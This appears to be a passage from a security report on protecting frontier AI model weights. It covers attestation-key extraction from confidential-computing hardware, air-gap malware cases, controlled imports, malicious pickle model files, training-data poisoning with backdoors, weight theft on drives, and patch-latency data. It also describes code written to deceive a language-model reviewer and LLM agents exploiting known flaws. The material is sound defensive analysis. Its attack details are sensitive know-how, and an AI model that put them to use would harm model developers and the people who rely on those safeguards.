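TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on current servers. It extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases "from fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Those keys made it possible to run AI workloads without any protection while the attestation still showed the GPU as protected.

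TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the way current processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. Someone watching the memory can't read a value but can tell when it reappears at the same address, and enough repetitions can reveal a secret. Intel's older version of SGX, for consumer computers, resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write. Restoring that protection on servers would require new hardware.

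SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail. According to SC Media, neither plans to issue a mitigation, which is consistent with their exclusion of physical attacks. AMD had done more about BadRAM, an earlier attack that made a memory module report the wrong size. Battering RAM, a later attack, evaded boot-time checks by changing the memory's behaviour only after the machine had started.

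An attacker who needs physical access to a machine may be able to choose which one. If a key server accepts any genuine processor, a thief can buy one, extract its attestation key at home and use a forged report to request the key that decrypts the weights. A developer can prevent this by accepting only processors it has registered as its own, which is possible when each chip has a unique attestation key, as AMD's do. The thief then has to tamper with one of the developer's servers. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centers resist such attacks better than other locations. The risk is therefore greater when a developer installs its model on a customer's premises, or when a state can reach the hardware before delivery.

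Researchers have also used patterns in encrypted memory to steal models directly. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights this way.

### Refusing keys to unpatched machines

Attestation reports include firmware versions, so a key server can refuse machines that lack a security update. This only works if an attacker can't forge the version. AMD's early system used the same signing key for every firmware version, so an attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, steal the key and sign a report that listed the newest version. Updating the firmware afterwards did not help, because the stolen key remained valid.

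Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how AMD changed this with SEV-SNP. Each chip contains a secret root seed, from which it derives a different seed for each security version, numbered from 0 to 255:

seed for version n − 1 = hash(seed for version n)

A hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Firmware at version 20 can therefore compute the seed for version 19 but not for version 21. The signing key depends on the seed, so older firmware can't sign as a newer version.

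Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers and version 21 fixes a serious flaw. After updating 600 servers, the operator sets the key server to refuse the key to any server running an older version. The other 400 can't load the model the next time they request the key, so the cluster loses 40 percent of its capacity until somebody updates them. The lost capacity makes the delay visible to the people who can install the patch. Without the rule, the 400 servers would keep running with the flaw, perhaps unnoticed.

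It also gives those people a reason to delay raising the minimum version. The manager responsible for capacity should therefore not decide alone when to raise it, and lowering it is a good candidate for two-person approval.

The method also has technical limits. A server that already has the key can keep running old firmware unless the operator checks it again, which is why the SL5 Standard requires continuous verification. Even then, withdrawing a key doesn't erase weights an intruder has already copied. Attestation covers only the components it measures, so it may not reveal an outdated baseboard management controller. The manufacturer also has to raise the security version number when it fixes a flaw, because several firmware releases can share the same number.

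For many flaws, a key server can distinguish repaired machines from vulnerable ones. In 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors could accept malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the processor works. AMD's updates for this and several similar flaws carried higher security versions, which a key server could check.

Attestation fails when the flaw is in the hardware that performs it. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an AMD EPYC processor of the Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP. They needed full control over the server's software and firmware storage but no physical access. The first part of their attack used a weakness that AMD had announced in 2021 without technical details, and the second exploited missing write protection for the memory that stores the seed. With the root seed, an attacker can derive the signing key for every version and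 so make an outdated machine appear fully patched.

Shen and Qin reported the first part to AMD in January 2026. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability, asked them to keep it secret until 12 May and published a security notice. For the second part, they propose changing the chip's fixed boot code or its circuits, which would help future processors but not those already in use. A cautious operator could refuse keys to all Milan machines, but would lose their entire capacity. Shen and Qin did not show the same attack on later generations.

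### Company claims and independent checks

Developers have published more about their plans to protect weights than evidence that the protection works. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, it said that two people had to authorise access to model weights. The same year, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular, published a design for confidential inference that keeps customers' prompts and the developer's weights encrypted whenever they are outside protected hardware. The design does not show that Anthropic's public service works this way, and it is not an independent check because Irregular helped write it. Irregular also sells security assessments to AI developers, as Gekker and colleagues disclose in their report.

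In 2024, OpenAI published a list of security goals that included encrypting model weights so that only authorised accelerators can decrypt them, which it described as a capability the industry still had to develop. In a separate description of its research systems, OpenAI said that sensitive access could require approval from several people. No independent test of these measures appears to be public.

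Amazon makes a stronger claim about Nitro, the hardware and software that run its cloud servers. It says its employees have no way to log in to these servers or read customers' data on them. In 2023 the security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would contradict the claim. This is better evidence than Amazon's word alone, but Amazon commissioned the review, and a sound design can still be implemented incorrectly. The claim also covers only Amazon's employees, not those of a developer that rents the servers.

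Outside assessments of AI developers mostly examine documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including measures to prevent theft. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not match practice, so a company could be more or less secure than its score suggests.

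Independent researchers have examined the processors themselves much more thoroughly. AMD and Google found several vulnerabilities when they jointly audited AMD's security firmware before SEV-SNP's release. AMD published part of the firmware's source code in 2023, and an outside researcher then found further flaws, some caused by typing errors. AMD had not published how it protected the root seed, so Shen and Qin had to work it out by reverse engineering.

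## Removable media and other transfers into an isolated cluster

An isolated cluster can't run for long without new material from outside. Researchers need new training data and code, administrators need containers, firmware and patches, and the security team needs current lists of known vulnerabilities. Some material also has to come out, such as error logs for a supplier's engineers or a finished model. If no network carries this material, people have to move it on USB drives, on external disks or inside new machines.

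Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored article, calls isolation "half of a control" because it governs the path into a network but not what travels along it. Sonatype sells software for checking imports, but the point doesn't depend on its products. The article also credits isolation with making each transfer a separate, deliberate event that the operator can count and inspect. An attacker who can't reach the cluster over a network will try to compromise one of those transfers, so the cluster's security depends on the procedure for handling them.

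### What has crossed air gaps

In 2008 someone at a US base in the Middle East plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop, and the Agent.BTZ worm spread through unclassified and classified networks. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn later said someone had used the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security.

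The worm was unsophisticated. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, describes it as a variant of an older worm that copied itself from drive to computer and back. The military could have largely contained it by switching off autorun, the Windows feature that starts programs on a drive as soon as someone plugs it in, or by wiping each drive before it moved between networks. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, and the Pentagon banned removable drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The military also lacked an inventory of its computers. When General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many were on the network, he could not get an answer in over a month.

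Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some of the officers who fought the worm told Shachtman they were not sure one was responsible. It is also unclear whether any secret data got out, since the classified networks had almost no internet connection the worm could have used to send it.

Stuxnet, a worm that security companies identified in 2010, also spread on removable drives. It searched for the Windows computers that engineers use to program industrial controllers, then altered the controllers' code and hid the changes. Because many of these computers have no network connection, Symantec concluded that the worm was probably meant to reach them on removable drives. Nobody has established how the worm first entered its target. Symantec suggested that a contractor or insider brought it in, but called this speculation.

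Stuxnet's target was probably Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the replacements. One part of its code raises the motors' frequency from 1,064 to as much as 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, which brings the rotors close to the speed at which they would fly apart. About 27 days later, another part slows the motors towards a standstill. However, Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of motor control that Stuxnet looks for, and these centrifuges often broke anyway.

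Albright and colleagues place the main damage attributed to Stuxnet between November 2009 and late January 2010. If Stuxnet caused it, the version responsible was probably an earlier one without the two features that accounts of Stuxnet tend to stress. One feature exploited a flaw in the way Windows displays shortcut files, which let Stuxnet run without the user starting a program. The other was drivers signed with valid certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In Symantec's timeline, the first signed driver dates from 25 January 2010 and the first variant that used the shortcut flaw dates from March.

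The missing check was therefore probably a basic one that would have stopped a drive from an outside computer from running a program on a computer that controlled machinery. The later variants would have passed stricter checks too, because their signatures were valid until July 2010 and no security company publicly reported the worm until June 2010, when it had already existed for at least a year.

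The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks it knew of that attackers had built to move information across air gaps. All 17 used USB drives, attacked Windows and were designed for espionage, though at least one could also sabotage equipment. More than 75 percent used malicious shortcut or autorun files.

Usually, the attacker first infects an internet-connected computer, for example by email. Malware there copies itself to any USB drive that someone plugs in, and runs when the drive reaches an isolated machine. It copies files from that machine onto the drive, and the connected computer sends them to the attacker when the drive comes back. About half of the frameworks could only carry data out, while the others could also bring in commands.

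ESET found no confirmed attack that used sound, radio waves or the other unusual channels researchers have demonstrated, and it recommends securing USB drives first. That is sensible, but the "17 out of 17" figure partly reflects ESET's decision to count only malware with an offline channel back to the attacker. This leaves out, for example, a destructive program that arrives inside new hardware and sends nothing back. ESET also notes that isolated machines don't send data to security companies, so malware on them can go unnoticed for years.

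Later discoveries fit the pattern. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal stole information from isolated government systems at least three times. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The campaign's malware passes commands through hidden folders on USB drives, according to Security Affairs' *APT37 combines cloud storage and USB implants to infiltrate air-gapped systems*.

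An infection can also arrive with new equipment, as happened to the chip manufacturer TSMC on 3 August 2018. Staff made a mistake while installing software for a new production machine, and a virus spread once they connected the machine to the company's network. Two days later, TSMC (2018) said it had recovered about 80 percent of the affected machines. According to TSMC's annual report, the company did not know that the new equipment contained malware, and the firewall failed to stop it from spreading. The incident delayed shipments and cost NT$2,596 million (US$85 million), but no confidential data was compromised.

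Nobody had made sure the new machine was clean before connecting it. TSMC has since introduced an automated system that prevents staff from installing unprotected machines. An AI cluster is exposed in the same way, because its servers, switches and storage units arrive with software or firmware already installed. The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires developers to test a sample of new accelerators, for example to see whether they reject unsigned firmware. This can reveal a fault in a whole batch but will probably miss a single altered unit. If an attacker tampers with one of 1,000 accelerators and the developer tests 50, the chance of finding it is 5 percent.

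A case from Japan shows that rules requiring scans of removable media are not enough. The army's rules required scans when a drive arrived and while it was in use. In March 2024, during relief work after an earthquake, the army received eight USB drives. Six of them carried malware previously linked to a Chinese hacking group, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), which relays an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei. Nobody noticed until February 2025, when a soldier reported a slow computer. By then, the infected drives had been in more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

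*Китайські флешки зламали військові системи японської армії*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, quotes an anonymous army representative as saying that many controls had failed and that the army couldn't explain how the drives got past the virus check. The article also reports that the drives were cheap counterfeits and that they may have been infected through careless manufacturing rather than a deliberate attack. Investigators could not find out where the drives had been bought.

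The army says no classified data leaked, because the virus could not send anything from the isolated computers over the internet. But in all of ESET's cases the drives carried the data, so to rule out a leak the army would also need to know that none of the drives used in those computers was later plugged into a connected one.

### A controlled import, step by step

NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) is a two-page guide for operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes such as factories and power plants. One of its first rules is that an organisation should buy and manage its own drives and treat all others as untrusted, which would have prevented the Japanese infection.

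The SL5 Standard, with its separate staging area, covers what happens before anything reaches a drive. Neither document sets out a whole import from start to finish, but their rules and ordinary software practice suggest this order:

| Step | What happens | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | A user names the exact file, version, source and purpose, and someone else approves it | Unnecessary imports and packages with misleading names |
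| 2. Download | A staging machine with no link to the cluster fetches the file | An attack during the download, which reaches only the staging machine |
| 3. Signature check | Staff verify the publisher's signature and the file's hash | A file that someone altered after publication |
| 4. Scanning | Scanners search for malware and vulnerable components | Known malware and known flaws |
| 5. Rebuilding or conversion | A disposable machine extracts the necessary content and writes it to a new, simpler file | Hidden code that scanners miss |
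| 6. Copying | Staff write the approved files to a wiped, registered drive | Infected drives and unapproved extra files |
| 7. One-way import | An import station reads the write-protected drive and checks the hashes again | Changes in transit and data leaving on the drive |
| 8. Testing | Separate machines inside the isolated network run the software | Faults and harmful behaviour that appear only in use |
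| 9. Release | Two people approve the file and sign it for use in the cluster | Software that skipped an earlier step |

The request matters more now that AI assistants write code. Sonatype points out that an assistant recommends packages from an outdated snapshot and can't distinguish a genuine package from an imitation published last week. Developers used to provide an informal check when they typed in package names themselves.

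A valid signature shows whose certificate was used to sign a file, but the file can still be malicious, as it was with Stuxnet, which used stolen certificates. A scan can also come back clean because the scanner failed to identify the software's components. Sonatype describes a scan of finished flight-control software that found no problems, although a third of the components had no usable version number and so could not be matched to a list of vulnerable versions.

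Components that seemed harmless when imported can also turn out to be vulnerable later. Sonatype recommends importing signed vulnerability data on a regular schedule and comparing it with an inventory of everything in the cluster. Without the inventory, the operator can't readily tell whether the cluster contains a vulnerable component, a problem similar to the one General Chilton faced in 2008.

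NIST recommends labelling each drive with who may use it, on which network and for what purpose. A log should record the user, the drive's serial number and the time of each use. Staff should scan drives before and after use, and reformat them before using them in a different environment. Computers should have autorun disabled and unnecessary ports blocked, with epoxy if necessary.

Reformatting a drive removes its files but doesn't replace the firmware in its controller chip. Malicious firmware can make a drive present itself as a keyboard and type commands. The Japanese counterfeits had controllers reprogrammed to report a capacity of one terabyte when the drives held at most 240 gigabytes. This is another reason to buy drives from a known supplier.

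The safest rule for imports is that a drive never leaves the cluster once it has entered. The operator can destroy drives after use or use a data diode instead of drives. Either choice removes the return trip that the frameworks in ESET's study relied on to get data out.

Testing is good at catching faulty updates but much worse at catching targeted sabotage. Stuxnet did nothing until it found enough motor controls of particular types, so it would have appeared harmless on a test bench without them. Malware written for an AI cluster could similarly stay inactive until it detected thousands of accelerators. The operator therefore needs barriers inside the cluster, like the firewall that failed at TSMC, to limit how far an infection can spread. All nine steps also take time, which is a problem when the import is an urgent patch.

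### Model files that can run code

Loading a model can be harmful, even though a model is mostly a list of numbers. For years, developers usually saved models made with PyTorch, the most widely used training library, in a format called pickle. A pickle file can store almost any object from a Python program, as a series of instructions for rebuilding it.

Some of these instructions call a function named in the file. An ordinary model file uses them to create the arrays that hold the weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating system commands. The commands run while the file is loading, with all the rights of the program that opened it. On an inference server, those rights may include access to other models' weights. Stuxnet similarly copied itself into engineers' project files so that it would run when somebody opened the project.

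Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. The file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader only has to copy the numbers into memory. It could still have bugs, but it is small enough for reviewers to check thoroughly.

The alternative is to keep using pickle and filter out dangerous files, which has proved unreliable. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. The attackers had put their code at the beginning of a deliberately damaged pickle file. Python follows the file's instructions in order, so it ran the code before it reached the damaged part.

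PyTorch's restricted loading mode permits only a limited set of instructions, and it became the default in version 2.6, released in 2025. In April 2025, the project disclosed that in earlier versions, a malicious file could run code even in this mode (CVE-2025-32434).

Converting pickle files to safetensors at the staging area is better, but the converter has to open the dangerous file first, so it should run on a disposable machine without a network connection. Only the new file should continue to the next step. Some published models also come with Python code that they need to run, and staff have to review this code like any other program. Conversion doesn't remove a backdoor in a model's weights.

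### Poisoned data

Converting files to another format doesn't help against poisoned training data either, because a web page written to plant a backdoor is ordinary text in any format. The SL5 Standard tells developers to treat such data as malicious code, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no screening reliably catches a sophisticated attacker.

The rules cover everything a model might take as input, including prompts, program code, configuration files, images and audio, and set stricter thresholds for training data and infrastructure code. Attackers can also target the screening tools by writing code that deceives a language model used to review it. Developers must record which version of the detector checked each dataset so that they can recheck the dataset when detection improves.

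Training datasets are so large that human review is difficult. Suppose a dataset has one billion documents and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would have to check about a million documents. At one minute each, that would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight people working full time for a year. Thiergart and colleagues allow developers to review only a sample.

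An attacker needs far fewer documents, only 250 in Anthropic's experiments. If a detector catches 90 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 2,500 can expect to get 250 through. Those 2,500 would be only 0.00025 percent of this dataset.

A detector with that success rate would still be useful because it would flag 2,250 related documents, and a reviewer who recognised the pattern could trace their source and remove the rest. Tracing the source depends on good records of where each document came from. If the developer discovers the poisoning after training has begun, those records also show which runs used the data and which checkpoints predate it.

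### Carrying weights out on a drive

Under the SL5 Standard, staff use encrypted drives for transfers too large for an enclave's egress limit, so those who move checkpoints between enclaves will routinely carry complete models.

A cap on network bandwidth does little to prevent the theft of a model if anyone can write to a drive unsupervised. Suppose a drive holds 30 terabytes, enough for 15 copies of a two-terabyte model. Sending 30 terabytes over a connection capped at one megabit per second would take 7.6 years, whereas a person who carries the full drive out of the building in an hour moves the data at the equivalent of 67 gigabits per second. Writing one copy to the drive takes about 17 minutes at an assumed speed of two gigabytes per second. If a thief could compress the model fourteenfold, it would take up 143 gigabytes and fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

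Encryption makes a lost or stolen drive unreadable if the courier never has the key. An export station inside the enclave can encrypt the files so that only protected hardware in the receiving enclave can decrypt them. But the key is so small that an attacker could leak it despite any practical bandwidth cap. The developer should therefore use a new key for each transfer and delete it once the data has arrived, so that the drive is then useless to a thief who did not already get the key.

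Encryption also prevents guards from seeing what is on a drive. Someone could put a stolen model on it instead of the approved experiment results, and the two would look equally random once encrypted. The export station therefore has to check the files against the approved request and record their hashes before it encrypts them.

A custody record lists each drive's serial number, its contents, everyone who handled it and the time of each handover. It reveals when a drive is missing, late or swapped for another, but it can't prove that nobody copied the drive on the way. NIST suggests either encryption or a locked container for moving drives within an organisation. For model weights, using both makes sense, with a numbered seal that shows whether anyone has opened the container.

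The record should include drives that were never meant to leave the cluster, such as failed storage drives. If a cluster has 10,000 drives and 1 percent fail each year, staff remove 100 a year, and the manufacturer may want them back under warranty. A failed drive may still hold a readable part of a checkpoint, and staff may be unable to erase it. NIST calls for documented sanitisation before disposal, which means destroying any drive that staff can't erase.

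Under two-person handling, drives follow the same approval rule as keys. One person prepares the drive, the other compares its contents with the request, and both sign the record. The comparison also catches honest mistakes if the second person actually inspects the contents.

These measures work only if nobody can write to a drive anywhere except the export station. A cluster of 2,500 servers with four USB ports each has 10,000 other places to plug in a drive, so NIST's advice to block unnecessary ports matters as much for exports as for imports.

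## Patch latency: how long a known flaw stays open

Patch latency is the time between a flaw's public disclosure and the installation of its fix on a given system. A patch that has to go through a controlled import may reach an isolated cluster days or weeks after the vendor publishes it. Connected systems can download the same patch within minutes, but most organisations still take weeks to install it everywhere.

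### Six stages of delay

The delay has six stages, and different people control them. The dates below are assumptions for an imaginary flaw in an inference server:

| Stage | Complete when | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Someone publishes the flaw | 0 |
| Release of a fix | The vendor publishes a patch that fits this system | 4 |
| Awareness | The operator knows which of its machines have the flaw | 7 |
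| Testing | The patch has run on trial machines without problems | 14 |
| Scheduling | The agreed maintenance period begins | 30 |
| Installation | The last affected machine runs the fixed version | 40 |

The patch latency is 40 days, and the operator controls at most 36 of them. For firmware, the wait for a fix can be much longer, as it was with the MegaRAC flaw in BMCs. Operators can also take a long time to learn of a flaw, as did those whose scanners skipped the disputed Ray flaw. Installation includes restarting any affected program that is already running, because it keeps using the old code even after the new file is on the disk.

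Patch latency is easy to confuse with two other periods. One is how long the flaw existed before anyone disclosed it. Heartbleed was in released software for two years before it became public, and no operator could have patched it during that time. The other is how long attackers could use the flaw against this system. If attackers discovered the imaginary flaw a week before its disclosure, they had 47 days to use it, seven more than the patch latency.

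### How soon attacks begin

Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed use in an attack. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, which measures from the patch's release instead. Mandiant's average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023, according to SC Media. It then fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means attacks came before the patch.

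*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) concludes from the latest average that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, but an average alone can't show that this is routine. If attackers exploited one flaw 200 days before its patch and nine others 14 days after theirs, the average would be about −7 days, even though the patch came first in nine of the ten cases.

Mandiant examined 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had used. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers used 97 of them (70 percent) before a patch was available and the other 41 only afterwards. Of those 41, attackers used 12 percent within a day of the patch, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month, according to CPO Magazine. An organisation that installed every patch on the day of its release would have patched before the first known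 attack in at most 30 percent of the 138 cases. Patching within a week would have reduced this to about 21 percent, and within a month to 13 percent.

This makes patching look less useful than it is, because the first attack usually hits only a few victims. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before Microsoft released a patch, and three more did so afterwards. An organisation that the earlier groups had not attacked could still protect itself from the later three by patching.

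The sample also leaves out flaws that nobody has seen attackers use, which is nearly all of them. The CVE catalogue has hundreds of thousands of entries, while CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) had just over 1,500 in February 2026. The falling average also doesn't mean that zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a patch exists, have suddenly become much more common. TechInformed reports that Google counted 90 of them in 2025 and 78 in 2024, and that the yearly number has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years.

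### How long organisations take

Verizon's annual study of data breaches shows that organisations are fixing known flaws more slowly. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the KEV flaws in their systems, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, these figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

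Attackers took advantage of slow patching. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, the first time in the study's 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen credentials. Mandiant found a similar share, 32 percent, in its own investigations.

The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion anonymised records, each covering one flaw on one machine. According to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), the analysis tracks each instance from the day CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. After 28 days, 35 percent were still open, up from 27 percent the year before. About 9 percent, or 47 million instances, had no realistic prospect of a fix.

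Abbasi also gives a median of only nine days from detecting an instance to closing it. This is well below Verizon's 43 days, probably because Verizon's figure measures the time to close every instance of a flaw. If an organisation patches 90 of its 100 servers by day nine and the last one on day 43, most instances close quickly but the flaw stays open for 43 days. The longer figure matters more for a cluster whose servers trust each other, because an intruder needs only one unpatched server.

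The nine-day median did not change from the previous year, but the workload grew from 296 million instances to 527 million. Abbasi therefore argues that defenders were working as fast as before but had far more to fix. He recommends automated patching, which Qualys sells, but Verizon also blames the number of flaws.

### From a published fix to a working exploit

A patch helps attackers as well as defenders because it shows where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the changed code, work out which input would reach that code in the old version, and write a program that sends it. For open-source software such as vLLM, the attacker can read the change as soon as the developers publish it, which may be before they release the new version.

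Language models can do much of the work of exploiting a published flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave GPT-4 tools and the public descriptions of 15 known flaws. It exploited 87 percent of them, but only 7 percent without the descriptions. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues built a system of cooperating models to rebuild the vulnerable software described in each CVE entry, write an exploit and check that it worked. It succeeded for 428 of 841 entries, at an average cost of $2.77.

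These experiments show that a public description of a flaw can be enough to produce an exploit cheaply, at least for software the researchers could run themselves. Successfully attacking a defended server is harder than getting an exploit to work on a test machine. But the models in both experiments are older and weaker than those attackers could use in 2026.

There is less evidence from real attacks. Verizon's announcement claims that AI has cut the time attackers need from months to hours, but its data end in October 2025, which Help Net Security notes was before the sharp rise in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Kutscher says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, but the count doesn't show how the attackers wrote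 their exploits.

There has been at least one apparent case since. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google has found with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. So AI probably already reduces the time it takes to develop an exploit, but nobody has measured by how much across real attacks.

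### CISA's deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster and let them postpone the rest. It gave AI as one reason, because AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attacks. Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04 sets deadlines according to four criteria:

- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue
- whether untrusted people can reach the affected system over a public network
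- whether attackers can automate every step of the attack
- whether a successful attack gives them total or only partial control

A decision table in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations:

| Can attackers automate it? Control gained | Not in KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | In KEV, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
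| No; partial | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| No; total | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes; partial | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes; total | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away. "Check" means the agency must also examine the system for signs of a break-in.

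These rules sometimes give agencies more time to patch isolated servers. Suppose a flaw in an inference server gives attackers total control and they can automate the attack. If nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, an agency has three days to fix it on an exposed server and 60 days on an isolated one. Once CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue, the agency has three days to fix it on the isolated server too.

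Exposure is harder to judge for a server behind a gateway. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, agencies have to identify assets that outsiders can reach at a routable internet address. An inference server may have no such address and still receive hostile requests through the gateway. An agency that treats the server as unexposed could postpone an urgent patch.

The directive binds civilian agencies of the federal executive branch. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts say so. A private company's training cluster is therefore not covered, but a cloud service that the company sells to the government may be. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies such services, made its own matching rules mandatory from 7 December 2026, when agencies must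 also start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026) will revoke the certification of providers that still don't follow the rules after 7 March 2027. It lets providers reduce a flaw's danger by other means, such as making it unreachable from the internet, instead of installing a full fix.

It is doubtful whether agencies can meet the shortest deadline, which is three days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA's Chris Butera as saying that at one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Those figures cover only one agency, and 1 percent can still be a lot of work. An agency with 100,000 open instances would have 1,000 urgent ones. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a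 hundred agencies can meet them.

InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* notes that the days are calendar days, so an agency that learns of a flaw on Friday evening has little more than one working day. In Abbasi's data, half the instances took longer than nine days to close. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the previous directive, from 2021, required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed its deadlines.

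In the most serious cases, CISA asks agencies to preserve evidence before they install the patch, because a restart erases whatever an intruder left in memory. According to Inside Privacy, the agency has two hours to decide whether it needs an investigation, 24 hours to collect evidence and patch, and 72 hours to complete a report. Collecting evidence adds work to the shortest patching deadline, but an agency that patched first might never learn that someone had already broken in.

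### The risk of waiting

A simple model shows what a shorter delay can achieve. Let r be the daily rate of successful attacks on an unpatched system and L the number of days it stays unpatched. If r is constant, the chance of at least one successful attack is:

risk = 1 − exp(−rL)

At an assumed rate of 0.02 per day, or roughly a 2 percent daily chance, the risk is 45 percent over 30 days, 24 percent over 14 days and 6 percent over three days. Shortening the patching delay from 30 days to three avoids most of the risk.

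If attackers have known about the flaw for a week before the patch is released, L is seven days longer for every operator. At the same rate, the risk is then 52 percent for an operator who takes 30 days to patch and 18 percent for one who takes three. Fast patching still lowers the risk a great deal, but not below 13 percent, because that much accumulates before the patch exists.

An operator can also lower r with a compensating control, a measure that reduces the risk from a flaw until the fix is installed, such as closing the port through which attackers would reach it. If isolation cuts r to a tenth, waiting 30 days to patch carries the same 6 percent risk as waiting three days on the connected system. This is the best argument for patching an isolated cluster more slowly, but it depends on the isolation being that effective.

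No one knows the rate r for a particular cluster, and it isn't constant. It may be low while only one group knows about the flaw, then jump when someone publishes an exploit. The model is useful for comparing delays, but its percentages are only as accurate as the assumed rate.

### The risk of installing

A patch can also break the system it is meant to protect. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues weighed this risk against the risk of attack in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002). The longer an operator waits, the more likely an attack becomes, but the risk from a bad patch falls as other users find its faults and the vendor corrects them. The best time to install the patch is when another day of waiting would raise the first risk as much as it lowers the second. Using data on 136 CVE entries, they put the best times at 10 and 30 days after a patch's release.

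Suppose a new patch has a 10 percent chance of seriously disrupting the system, this chance falls by 18 percent for every day the operator waits, and a disruption does as much harm as a break-in. On a connected system with a break-in rate of 0.02 per day, waiting one day lowers the patch risk by 1.8 percentage points but raises the attack risk by about 2 points, so the operator should install the patch immediately. On an isolated system with a rate of 0.002 per day, waiting one day raises the attack risk by only 0.2 points, so waiting is worthwhile until about day 12, when the remaining patch risk is around 1 percent.

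These numbers are invented, but they show why the same patch can be urgent on one system and better left for a week or two on another. If a break-in would do much more harm than a disruption, as the theft of a frontier model's weights probably would, the best time to patch is earlier. The 10- and 30-day figures from 2002 are out of date for exposed systems, because attackers now often have a working exploit before the patch is ten days old.

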